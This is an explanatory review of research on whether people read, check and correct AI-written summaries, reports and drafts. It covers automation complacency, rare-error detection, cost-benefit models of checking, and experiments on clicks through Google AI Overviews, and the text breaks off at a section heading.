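# Do People Read What AI Writes? Reliance on AI Summaries and Reports, and the Quality of Human Review

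## What it means to read and review AI-written text

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write many of the documents people encounter at work. Search engines place a short answer above their results, meeting tools send out minutes, and clinical software turns recorded consultations into notes or letters. Research tools return long reports with citations, and coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a person's behalf, propose changes to programs. Any of these texts may contain a hallucination, a statement that the model made up or that its sources don't support. The usual safeguard is a person who looks at the text before anyone relies on it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calls human review "load-bearing" for AI governance because the European Union's AI Act and many company guidelines assume that reviewers can scrutinise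 what they approve.

The amount of AI-written text is large and growing. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) describes a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026 in which 52% of US workers said they used AI in their jobs and 15% said they used it daily. Among the workers who used AI, the most common uses were writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%), while 16% used it for coding assistance. AI tools also create documents where nobody wrote any before. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of AI-written minutes in automotive engineering, 40 survey participants estimated that, on average, 38.5% of meetings had minutes. A tool that covered every meeting would produce about two and a half times as many. These figures measure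 use and output rather than reading, and a person can count as a user of AI Overviews without having finished reading one.

### Readers and reviewers

People come to AI-written text as readers, who use it to learn or decide something, or as reviewers, whose job is to check a text or an AI system's proposed action before it takes effect. Readers mostly deal with AI summaries, short texts that condense one or more sources. Reviewers mostly deal with AI drafts, documents that an AI system writes for a person to check and then sign, send or approve. Programmers who work with coding agents also review actions when the agent stops to show a permission prompt, a request for approval before it runs a command or changes a file.

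Readers and reviewers of AI-written text have different duties. Someone who looks up a museum's opening hours, reads the AI summary and closes the page has made a zero-click search, a web search in which the user opens none of the results. That person has probably lost nothing, since a summary is meant to save people from reading the source. But when a doctor signs an AI-written letter without reading it, the patient and the pharmacist will take the signature to mean that somebody checked the letter against the case.

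### Opening, reading, checking, correcting

Opening, reading, checking and correcting a document are four different things, though they are easily confused. Suppose a manager receives a 10,000-word AI report on a possible supplier and must approve it before it goes to the board. That length is high for a research tool, but realistic. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark that ran 16 configurations on the same 144 cases, reports from Perplexity's research tool averaged 8,987 words and those from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research averaged 5,298. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) gives averages of several tens of thousands of characters for the tools of OpenAI, Google and the Chinese service Doubao.

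Opening the report takes a second or two. A document system will log that someone opened it, but the log is evidence only that the file was on a screen.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. At that rate, reading 10,000 words once takes 42 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need 33 to 57 minutes, and people reading in a second language need longer. The average may be too high for the general public, because most participants were university students. In one study that tested both groups, students read at 248 words a minute and people from the wider community at 218.

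The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that people read at different speeds for different purposes: 200 words a minute for learning, 300 for ordinary reading and 450 for skimming. Skimming would cut the manager's reading time for the report to 22 minutes. Brysbaert found no evidence for these distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for particular words. A review of speed reading that Brysbaert cites concluded that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, so a manager who approves the report within ten minutes of opening it has not read it in any ordinary sense.

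None of this time covers checking, which means comparing the text with its sources or with independent knowledge. Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying for fact retrieval, so the 238 words a minute applies to reading for comprehension or pleasure. The number of citations gives some idea of how much work checking adds. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), reports of only 1,500 to 4,000 words had a median of 78 in-text citations in one round of collection and 74 in another. If the manager's much longer report had only 75, and opening each source and finding the relevant passage took two minutes (an optimistic assumption for technical material), checking would add two and a half hours to the 42 minutes of reading.

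Naito argues that before judging a passage, a reviewer also has to work out whether it is a reported fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation. Someone who looks at a thermometer already knows that the figure is a temperature. A general-purpose model's output can be any of these kinds of statement, so the reviewer still has to identify which one it is, however accurate the model becomes.

Reading a text and checking it can lead to opposite verdicts. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a model write a review of papers that it had itself selected as most relevant. The review seemed competent at first, but when they checked its quality, they found that it lacked depth and reliability. A fluent hallucination looks like the sentences around it, so a careful reader who opens no sources will notice it only if it contradicts something in the text or something the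 reader already knows. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers long took clear prose as a proxy for clear thought and thorough description as a proxy for thorough method, and argues that neither works now that AI can produce long, competent prose on demand.

The last act is correcting, which means changing the text or sending it back. It does not follow automatically from the others. The manager may find a doubtful figure and let it stand because the board meets in an hour, or may rewrite three clumsy sentences without having verified any of them. Labels for human involvement tend not to distinguish these acts clearly. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out a scale from E0 to E4. E0 is for text that somebody accepted without review, E1 for text checked only by automated tools, E2 for text a person reviewed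 in part, and E3 for text a person reviewed in full. E4 is for structured validation, such as independent checking of claims. The scale is more exact than saying only that a human reviewed the text, but a manager who read all 10,000 words and opened no source could still plausibly claim E3.

### Complacency, bias and nominal review

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed, and two of their terms recur throughout the research on AI text. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works. Suppose a project manager compares the AI minutes of a weekly meeting with her own notes for a month and finds them accurate. By the third month she files them without checking them, while answering email, and does not notice when the tool leaves out a changed delivery date. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*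 (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

Automation bias is following an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can happen even when the person is looking straight at the screen. Suppose a doctor has a chart open that lists a penicillin allergy, but the AI-drafted referral letter lists no known allergies. The doctor assumes the software has picked up a more recent entry and signs the letter. Unlike the project manager, who never saw the evidence against the minutes, the doctor saw the evidence against the letter but gave it too little weight.

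Nominal review is review that takes place on paper but would rarely stop or correct a faulty output. The term describes how the review is arranged, not the reviewer's state of mind. A well-documented example from before the spread of generative AI is the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna program flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is enough time to read about five words. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", rejected as incorrect the description of doctors denying claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. On the former employees' account,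 neither complacency nor bias is needed to explain the result, because even alert and sceptical doctors would have had no patient file in front of them to check the denial against.

Naito gives a general condition under which review becomes nominal. Substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. The manager with the supplier report needs a little over three hours to read and check it. If five such reports arrived each day and the manager had six hours to review them, that time would cover less than 40% of the work. Some reports would go unreviewed, or all of them would be reviewed less thoroughly, while approvals continued as before. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and it doesn't address how diligent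 people are when they do have the time.

### What people left unread before AI

A finding that most people do not check AI text means little unless we know how they treat other text, which they often don't check either. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. People had shared about 75% of the forwarded links without first clicking on them, and the share was higher for politically extreme content and for content that matched the user's own politics. Sundar told Penn State that this was a big surprise because he had assumed that people who share something have read and thought about it. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere, and the data come from one platform. Even allowing for that, people commonly passed on texts without opening them several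 years before AI chatbots became widely used.

The best-known experiment on unread text concerns contracts. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken 29 to 32 minutes to read at 250 to 280 words a minute, which implies about 8,000 words, nearly as long as the manager's report. A "quick join" button let participants skip the policy, and 74% did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, so they would have had to read more than 6,000 words a minute to finish it. Everyone was shown the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included clauses that passed users' data to employers and to the US National Security Agency, and that took a first-born child as payment. About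 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed.

A later study of older adults, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, had similar results. In it, 83.4% of participants accepted terms under which they would give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". According to York University, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, although some participants said people should read such policies.

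These results set a low baseline, but mostly for readers, since new users of a social network aren't paid to study the terms and can't change them. Reviewers are more fairly compared with professionals who check human work under time pressure. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were on average less likely to be valid. Researchers who find doctors or programmers approving faulty AI drafts should therefore also report, where possible, how many faulty human drafts the same people approve.

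### What the measurements capture

Each common measure captures a different act. A click shows that somebody opened a page. Time on a page shows the most time a person could have spent reading, since they may have been doing something else, but a very short time rules out a full reading. Edits show only the corrections that leave a trace. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), an experiment on note-taking, compared AI-generated passages with users' final notes and found some evidence that people with fully automated notes accepted them more passively. The comparison missed additions, deletions and reordering along the way, and users may have checked the passages they left unchanged and found them correct. Self-reports record what people believe, or are willing to say, about their habits.

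The catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, comes closest to measuring whether checking works. It is easy to confuse with the approval rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through. If 50 of 1,000 AI drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who stops 40 of those 50 and nothing else has a catch rate of 80% and an approval rate of 96%. If the reviewer grows careless and stops only 10, the catch rate falls to 20% and the approval rate rises to 99%. As Naito points out, the organisation sees only the errors that someone caught. Its records now show 10 faulty drafts instead of 40, so the AI system appears to have improved. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually use planted errors, mistakes they add to an output to see whether a reviewer finds them.

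## Theories of why people stop checking

The reviewer whose catch rate fell from 80% to 20% may never have decided to work less carefully. Psychologists explain such a fall mainly by changes in people's attention when a machine rarely fails. In an economic account, the decision to check depends on what the reviewer stands to gain from it, so stopping can be a reasonable choice.

### Watching a machine that usually works

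Much of the psychology comes from factories, power plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. One of these is to watch the machine and step in, or call someone, when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to watching for rare faults. She cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to catch these faults, which raises the question of who will notice when an alarm fails. Plants traditionally had operators keep a written log to make them look at a steady system, but Bainbridge observed that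 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw a more basic difficulty, which is that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task". A computer can take more factors into account than a person and work through them faster, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no sound basis for doing so if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

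The retreat to judging what looks acceptable also applies to AI-written text. A manager who can't spend two and a half hours opening 75 sources will probably ask whether the report seems plausible, and a fluent report usually seems plausible. The half-hour limit and the problem of real time don't apply directly, because an AI draft stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, and a referral letter can usually wait until the afternoon.

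Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the ones it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied.

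When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could see the failures but missed them when they had other tasks. It is hard to call this laziness, since someone with three tasks has good reason to concentrate on the two that no machine is doing. The constant group also included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that a machine's predictability can dull attention even when the machine performs badly.

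The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, so the volunteers' inexperience does not explain the result. The review also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, like the doctor who signed the letter that left out the penicillin allergy. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no warning, as when a programmer doesn't look for a security flaw because the AI review tool reported none. According to the review, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both. If so, a reminder to "check carefully" will do little for a reviewer who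 has other work to do, because it doesn't reduce the competing demands on their attention.

### Rare errors

People who are actively looking for something also miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives figures from the 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this in visual search. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same pattern in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in baggage, and signs of cancer in mammograms and skin images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce.

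Reading medical images resembles document review more closely than the older vigilance experiments do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like. The targets can be very rare. Screening in North America finds about three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women.

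A large dataset from a baggage-screening game suggests that people are more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may exist because the rare ones were harder to recognise. If the pattern holds for text, a reviewer could still catch a tool's common mistakes, such as misspelt names, but miss an invented court case because they have never seen the tool produce one.

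When errors become rarer, fewer can get through even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the miss rates Wolfe found, people would miss 35 of 500 targets in one set of 1,000 displays, and 3 of 10 targets in another set of 1,000. The rare-target effect alone is therefore no reason to prefer a less accurate AI system. But a company can't assume that the catch rate it measured on an error-prone tool still applies to a better one.

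Whether errors are rare also depends on whether one counts citations or reports. Suppose each of the 75 citations in the manager's report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A reviewer who opens them one at a time is in the same position as a participant in Wolfe's 1% condition, and would rarely see an error. Yet 53% of such reports would contain at least one wrong citation, so an organisation that counts faulty reports would call errors common.

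Psychologists disagree about what causes the effect. Early work held that people who rarely see a target become more willing to answer "not there". Eye-tracking studies later found that searchers often never look directly at rare targets, and are more likely to dismiss them when they do. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether mind wandering explains the misses. Their 60 participants each completed 1,420 searches for a coloured T among L shapes. A T was present in 10% of the displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the participant had been thinking about the task or something else.

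In a study by Dewis and colleagues, people missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, minds had wandered more often in the group that rarely saw one. In most of the statistical comparisons, target frequency explained little more once the analysis included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, since some competing models fitted almost as well and two decades of earlier work point to other causes too. They also suspect that asking people about their attention brought it back to the task, which would make the true effect larger than the one they measured. The study used simple shapes and a target prevalence of 10%, far above that of many real searches. It still connects the rare-target effect with complacency, because in both cases attention has left the task. Mind wandering would also fit the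 decline in catch rates over a long session that some experiments with planted errors find.

### When checking is worth the time

The economic account doesn't need any lapse of attention. Suppose a document has a chance p of containing a serious error. Checking the document costs c, and if there is an error, the check finds it with probability d. An error that gets through causes a loss L. (In Naito's inequality, L stood for the time a review takes; here it is the loss.) On average, a reviewer gains from checking when

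p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold: checking pays only if p is greater than c / (d × L).

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 70% of errors, and an error that is missed takes 300 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time on average if more than 4.8% of documents contain an error, a threshold calculated as 10 / (0.7 × 300). The table shows the results for 1,000 documents, with all times in minutes.

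| Chance of error | Reviewer checks? | Errors that get through | Time spent checking | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 30 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| 10% | No | 100 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 4% | Yes | 12 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 13,600 |
| 4% | No | 40 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

When the AI system's error rate is 10%, a sensible reviewer checks everything, and 30 errors get through. If the rate drops to 4%, the same reviewer stops checking, and 40 errors get through. The better tool leads to more errors in the finished documents, even though the total time lost to checking and missed errors falls from 19,000 to 12,000 minutes. Continuing to check would have let through only 12 errors but would have taken 1,600 minutes more than it saved. The number of errors that get through doesn't drop below the original 30 until the tool's error rate is under 3%.

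People who have stopped checking may be acting reasonably. It isn't worth spending ten minutes verifying a summary of a museum's opening hours, for example. Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time a missed error would waste. If it wasted 30,000 minutes rather than 300, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.048%, and a reviewer who skipped the check at a 4% error rate would lose far more time on average than they saved. A doctor's letters could include both low-stakes and high-stakes documents, so treating them all the same way would be wrong for some.

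Not checking does harm mainly when other people bear the loss. Suppose the reviewer bears only a third of the loss from an error, or 100 minutes, and colleagues or customers bear the rest. The error rate above which checking saves the reviewer time then rises to 14.3%. If 10% of documents contain an error, skipping the checks saves the reviewer 3,000 minutes over 1,000 documents but loses everyone else an extra 14,000. This can happen even when the reviewer is alert and well informed about the tool. Employers can make it worse by rewarding output alone, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes finding nothing wrong has produced nothing that a manager can count. In an essay published by the University of Hong Kong, Fahn and Li describe verification as invisible work that firms need to make visible, for instance by giving credit for catching a subtle error.

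Harm also follows when the reviewer misjudges p, which is easy to do. With a 10% error rate and a 70% chance of finding each error, a check turns up a problem only 7% of the time, and about 23% of reviewers would find nothing in their first 20 documents. A reviewer who concludes from such a run that the tool is safe and stops checking will stop collecting evidence about it. If the supplier later changes the model, or the reviewer starts using it for a harder kind of document, p may rise without the reviewer noticing, and any errors that are found will be found later, in somebody else's work.

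The formula treats c and d as fixed, but the psychological findings suggest that they aren't. If rarer errors are harder to notice, d falls as the AI system improves. A drop in d from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 4.8% to 6.7%, so the reviewer would have reason to stop checking sooner. c is the value of whatever else the reviewer could have done with those ten minutes. For the doctor with a full waiting room, it is higher than the ten minutes alone would imply.

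### Effort and trust in a fact-checking experiment

Reviewers who know which cases the AI system is most likely to get wrong can concentrate on those instead of checking everything or nothing. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how an organisation should divide such cases between people and AI, and then tested the answer.

Their model concerns yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a statement is true. An AI system gives each statement a probability x of being true. These probabilities are calibrated, which means that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true. The designer of the process can let the AI system decide a case alone, or pass the case to a person and disclose all, part or none of the prediction.

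The designer's choice then depends on one function, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI system's predicted probability that the statement is true. V(x) already includes the effects of looking things up, making less effort and misjudging the odds, so the designer doesn't need to know why people respond as they do. The benchmark is the accuracy of someone who copies the AI system, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. If the prediction is 90%, the copier answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. If it is 20%, the copier answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than this on average. Where V(x) is below the benchmark, people must therefore be giving the prediction too little weight, and the designer will get better results by leaving them out. Where V(x) is above it, people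 are more accurate than the AI system alone, and the designer should give them the case.

How much the designer should disclose depends on the shape of V, the accuracy of people's decisions as a function of the prediction x they are shown. Suppose the predictions for two statements are 30% and 70%. The designer could disclose each number or report 50% for both. If V is convex (curves upwards), average accuracy is at least as high with the exact numbers. Confident predictions could in principle reduce people's effort so much that V curved downwards, and vaguer predictions would then produce better decisions. The model assumes that accuracy depends only on x, not on how the designer words the prediction or which mix of cases it covers.

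To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States and asked each to judge 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. Each statement appeared beside a calibrated prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer and could improve their chance of winning a further $20 by giving accurate probabilities. They saw the right answer after each statement.

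Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, barely more than the 73.3% they would have got by always copying the AI system. Their own judgment helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI's prediction was 50%, and so no help, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 100% than when it was 50%. This fits the cost-benefit formula, because a more extreme prediction leaves a smaller chance of error for a search to find. The formula does not explain why people then overruled the predictions too often. They did so mostly because they were overconfident in what they knew or had found. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and people who had consulted no outside source were especially poor at judging how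 certain to be. The economists estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI predictions would have added only 0.1.

A second round, with 80,000 judgements at 40 per person, compared five ways of dividing the work. People were right 68.9% of the time without AI predictions and 72.3% with them. Accuracy was about the same (72.5%) when people saw only one of three broad probability levels instead of the exact figure. It rose to 74.9% when the AI system alone decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with its predictions shown. Hiding the predictions for the cases people judged lowered accuracy only to 74.7%, so almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from people and the AI system working on the same ones.

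People also made less effort overall when they were shown the predictions. They reported using an outside source for 63.0% of statements, down from 69.4%, and spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement, down from 48.3. The quality of what they found out for themselves barely changed on average, but it fell for statements that the AI system rated as probably false.

Many participants skipped the search but still preferred their own opinion to the AI's prediction. This complicates the claim that people simply trust AI too much, because participants who did would have copied the confident predictions and matched the benchmark. Skipping the search is reasonable when the prediction is 95%, but then answering "false" on a hunch is a mistake. Records of time spent or links opened can't show whether somebody deferred to the AI system or ignored it.

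People can give AI predictions too little weight for different reasons. Agarwal and other colleagues earlier found that professional radiologists also did this. In a model where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave 0.26 to the AI prediction and 0.87 to their own information, while the fact-checkers gave 0.8 to the prediction and 1.6 to their own information. One hypothesis in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* is that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

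The experiment differs from reviewing an AI draft. Participants judged one short statement at a time, with an honest probability beside it, and learned immediately whether they were right. A 10,000-word report doesn't give a probability for each sentence, and its reader may have no prior opinion to be overconfident about. Deference could well be the more common failing in that setting. Studies that measure only whether people catch planted errors can't show which failing is more common, because participants have no chance to wrongly reject a sound output.

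### The verification burden

A person checking an AI draft doesn't know what an error will look like or how many places there are to look, unlike someone searching for a coloured T among 16 shapes on a screen. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls the resulting strain the "verification burden". She argues that people who create something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough. People who verify something must decide what to check and how, without knowing whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. It is also less obvious to them when to stop. According to the article's headline, errors are cancelling out the productivity gains from AI. Feigh's argument explains why checking is tiring and slow, but that much larger claim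 would also require measuring whether the time lost exceeds the time saved.

The cost-benefit formula can supply a stopping rule, though a demanding one. Suppose a document has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the same ten-minute check finds 70% of errors. If the check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 3.2%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the reviewer should stop. If the initial chance was 20%, one clean check lowers it to 7%, and a second check is worth the time. If that check also finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. The calculation assumes that a second check is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic, because an error that survived one check is probably harder to see.

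Reviewers need to know p and d to apply this rule, but they usually know neither. One conscientious reviewer might stop after three citations while another opened all 75 in the same report, and neither could tell who had judged it correctly. This uncertainty gives workers an understandable reason to fall back on a fixed routine, such as reading the executive summary and opening a few links, whatever the document's actual risk.

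Bainbridge mentions a 1980 experiment in which operators who had a computer's help still made every decision themselves. Checking the computer's version only added to their workload, and the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it. The equivalent for an AI draft is an expert who researches the question from scratch to be sure of the answer. That expert has not been complacent, but the draft has saved no time.

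The burden of checking depends on what the reviewer knows. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes two problems for people without the relevant expertise. They may not know what a good legal clause or a sound piece of code looks like, and so can't judge the one in front of them. And when something does go wrong, they may not recognise it as a failure or be able to find the cause. Their d in the formula is therefore low. Halving it from 0.7 to 0.35 would double the threshold to 9.5%, so a ten-minute check is often not worth a novice's time even when errors are fairly common, although novices most need protection from a bad draft.

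Experts can lose this ability too. Bainbridge argued that people develop practical knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that they retrieve it less efficiently when they seldom need it. The people who monitored early automated plants had once run the process by hand, and they relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This is consistent with the 2010 review's finding that training fails to prevent automation bias, because training can give reviewers the knowledge to recognise an error once they look without making them more likely to look.

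*'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes how the same loss could happen in offices that produce large amounts of AI text. If expert reviewers resign, their employers may replace them with junior colleagues who trust the AI system more and approve its work quickly. Reviews would then be faster but quality would decline, and the juniors would have fewer chances to develop the judgement that made their predecessors useful.

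## Field experiments and browsing records: do people open the sources?

If people check only when they stand to gain from it, readers of search summaries should rarely open the sources, because most searches matter little and an answer is already on the screen. Opening a source is the only step towards checking that leaves a clear trace, since browsing software can record which page a person visits next.

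### A month of Google searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of the others.

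The median summary was 67 words, short enough to read in about 17 seconds at Brysbaert's average reading speed. Most summaries (88%) cited at least three sources.

These figures cannot show that the summaries caused people to click less, because the searches that trigger summaries differ from those that don't. A summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of their bank wants the bank's website and will click on it, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may find the answer in the text under the first result and not click, even without an AI summary. Search pages with summaries would therefore probably get fewer clicks even if the summaries had no effect.

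Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary was present. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, since a model can adjust only for measured factors, and the wording of a search doesn't fully reveal what the person wanted.

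A second difficulty is that the tracking software recorded the addresses people visited but not what was on the pages, so the researchers ran the same searches again in April. Google may have shown a summary in March and none in April, or the reverse. If such changes were random, they would mix the two groups and make the gap between them look smaller than it was. The researchers also counted a click only if the next address matched a link on the page they collected in April, so they would have missed clicks on results that had since disappeared. They looked for only the first three sources in each summary, though if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted a click on it as a click in the summary. The comparison between 8% and 15% is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

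Google called the study flawed and said that its search engine still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day", according to MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google's metamorphosis*. Google could still send that many clicks even if the share of searches that lead to a click is falling.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Random assignment removes the problem of different questions. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal (not the Agarwal of the fact-checking experiment) and Ananya Sen built a Chrome extension that could delete Google's AI Overviews before the user saw them. They recruited US participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All participants said that Google was their main search engine and Chrome their only browser. The researchers also used the extension to check the previous 20 days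 of browsing, and excluded people who had hardly used the computer for anything except surveys.

That left 1,065 participants. The extension randomly assigned each of them to one of three conditions for two weeks in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service, whenever they searched. Agarwal and Sen's preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), planned for about 1,500 people but estimated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

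About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview, or would have without the extension. The table compares the first two groups on those searches and the rest. It includes clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including links in the summary, but excludes clicks on advertisements.

| Type of search | Group | Clicks per search | Zero-click searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a summary | Summaries shown | 0.38 | 72% |
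| Triggers a summary | Summaries hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| Triggers no summary | Summaries shown | 0.63 | 50% |
| Triggers no summary | Summaries hidden | 0.66 | 47% |

These averages come from the April 2026 draft, which reported that summaries reduced clicks by 38% and made zero-click searches 33% more common. PPC Land dates the latest revision to 17 June. The revised abstract of Agarwal's *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026) gives 39.8% and 34.5%, which are the figures to use. Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) cites a second randomised experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, which also found that clicks fell by about 40%.

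The last two rows of the table cover pages without a summary, as a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

The table also helps show how much differences in the type of question might have distorted the browsing records. Searches that would trigger a summary got 0.05 fewer clicks than other searches when summaries were hidden, and 0.25 fewer when they were shown. In this sample, the type of question therefore accounted for about a fifth of the raw difference in clicks, and the summaries for most of the rest. Much of the gap Pew Research Center found was probably also an effect of the summaries, although Pew had different participants and counted clicks differently.

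People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. The control group averaged 98 searches per person, about five more than the group without summaries, a difference well within chance. Over two weeks, people who saw summaries clicked through to about 16 pages from the affected searches, while people who didn't clicked through to between 23 and 24. Across all searches, including those with no summary, clicks per search were about 19% lower with summaries shown (0.52) than with them hidden (0.64). The overall loss will grow if summaries appear more often. Liu cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that summaries appeared on 43% of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

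Nearly all of the effect came from searches where the summary was at the very top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was lower down, the rates were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Agarwal and Sen did not randomise the position, so Google may have put summaries lower on the page for questions that people wanted to explore anyway.

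### Satisfaction, click quality and AI Mode

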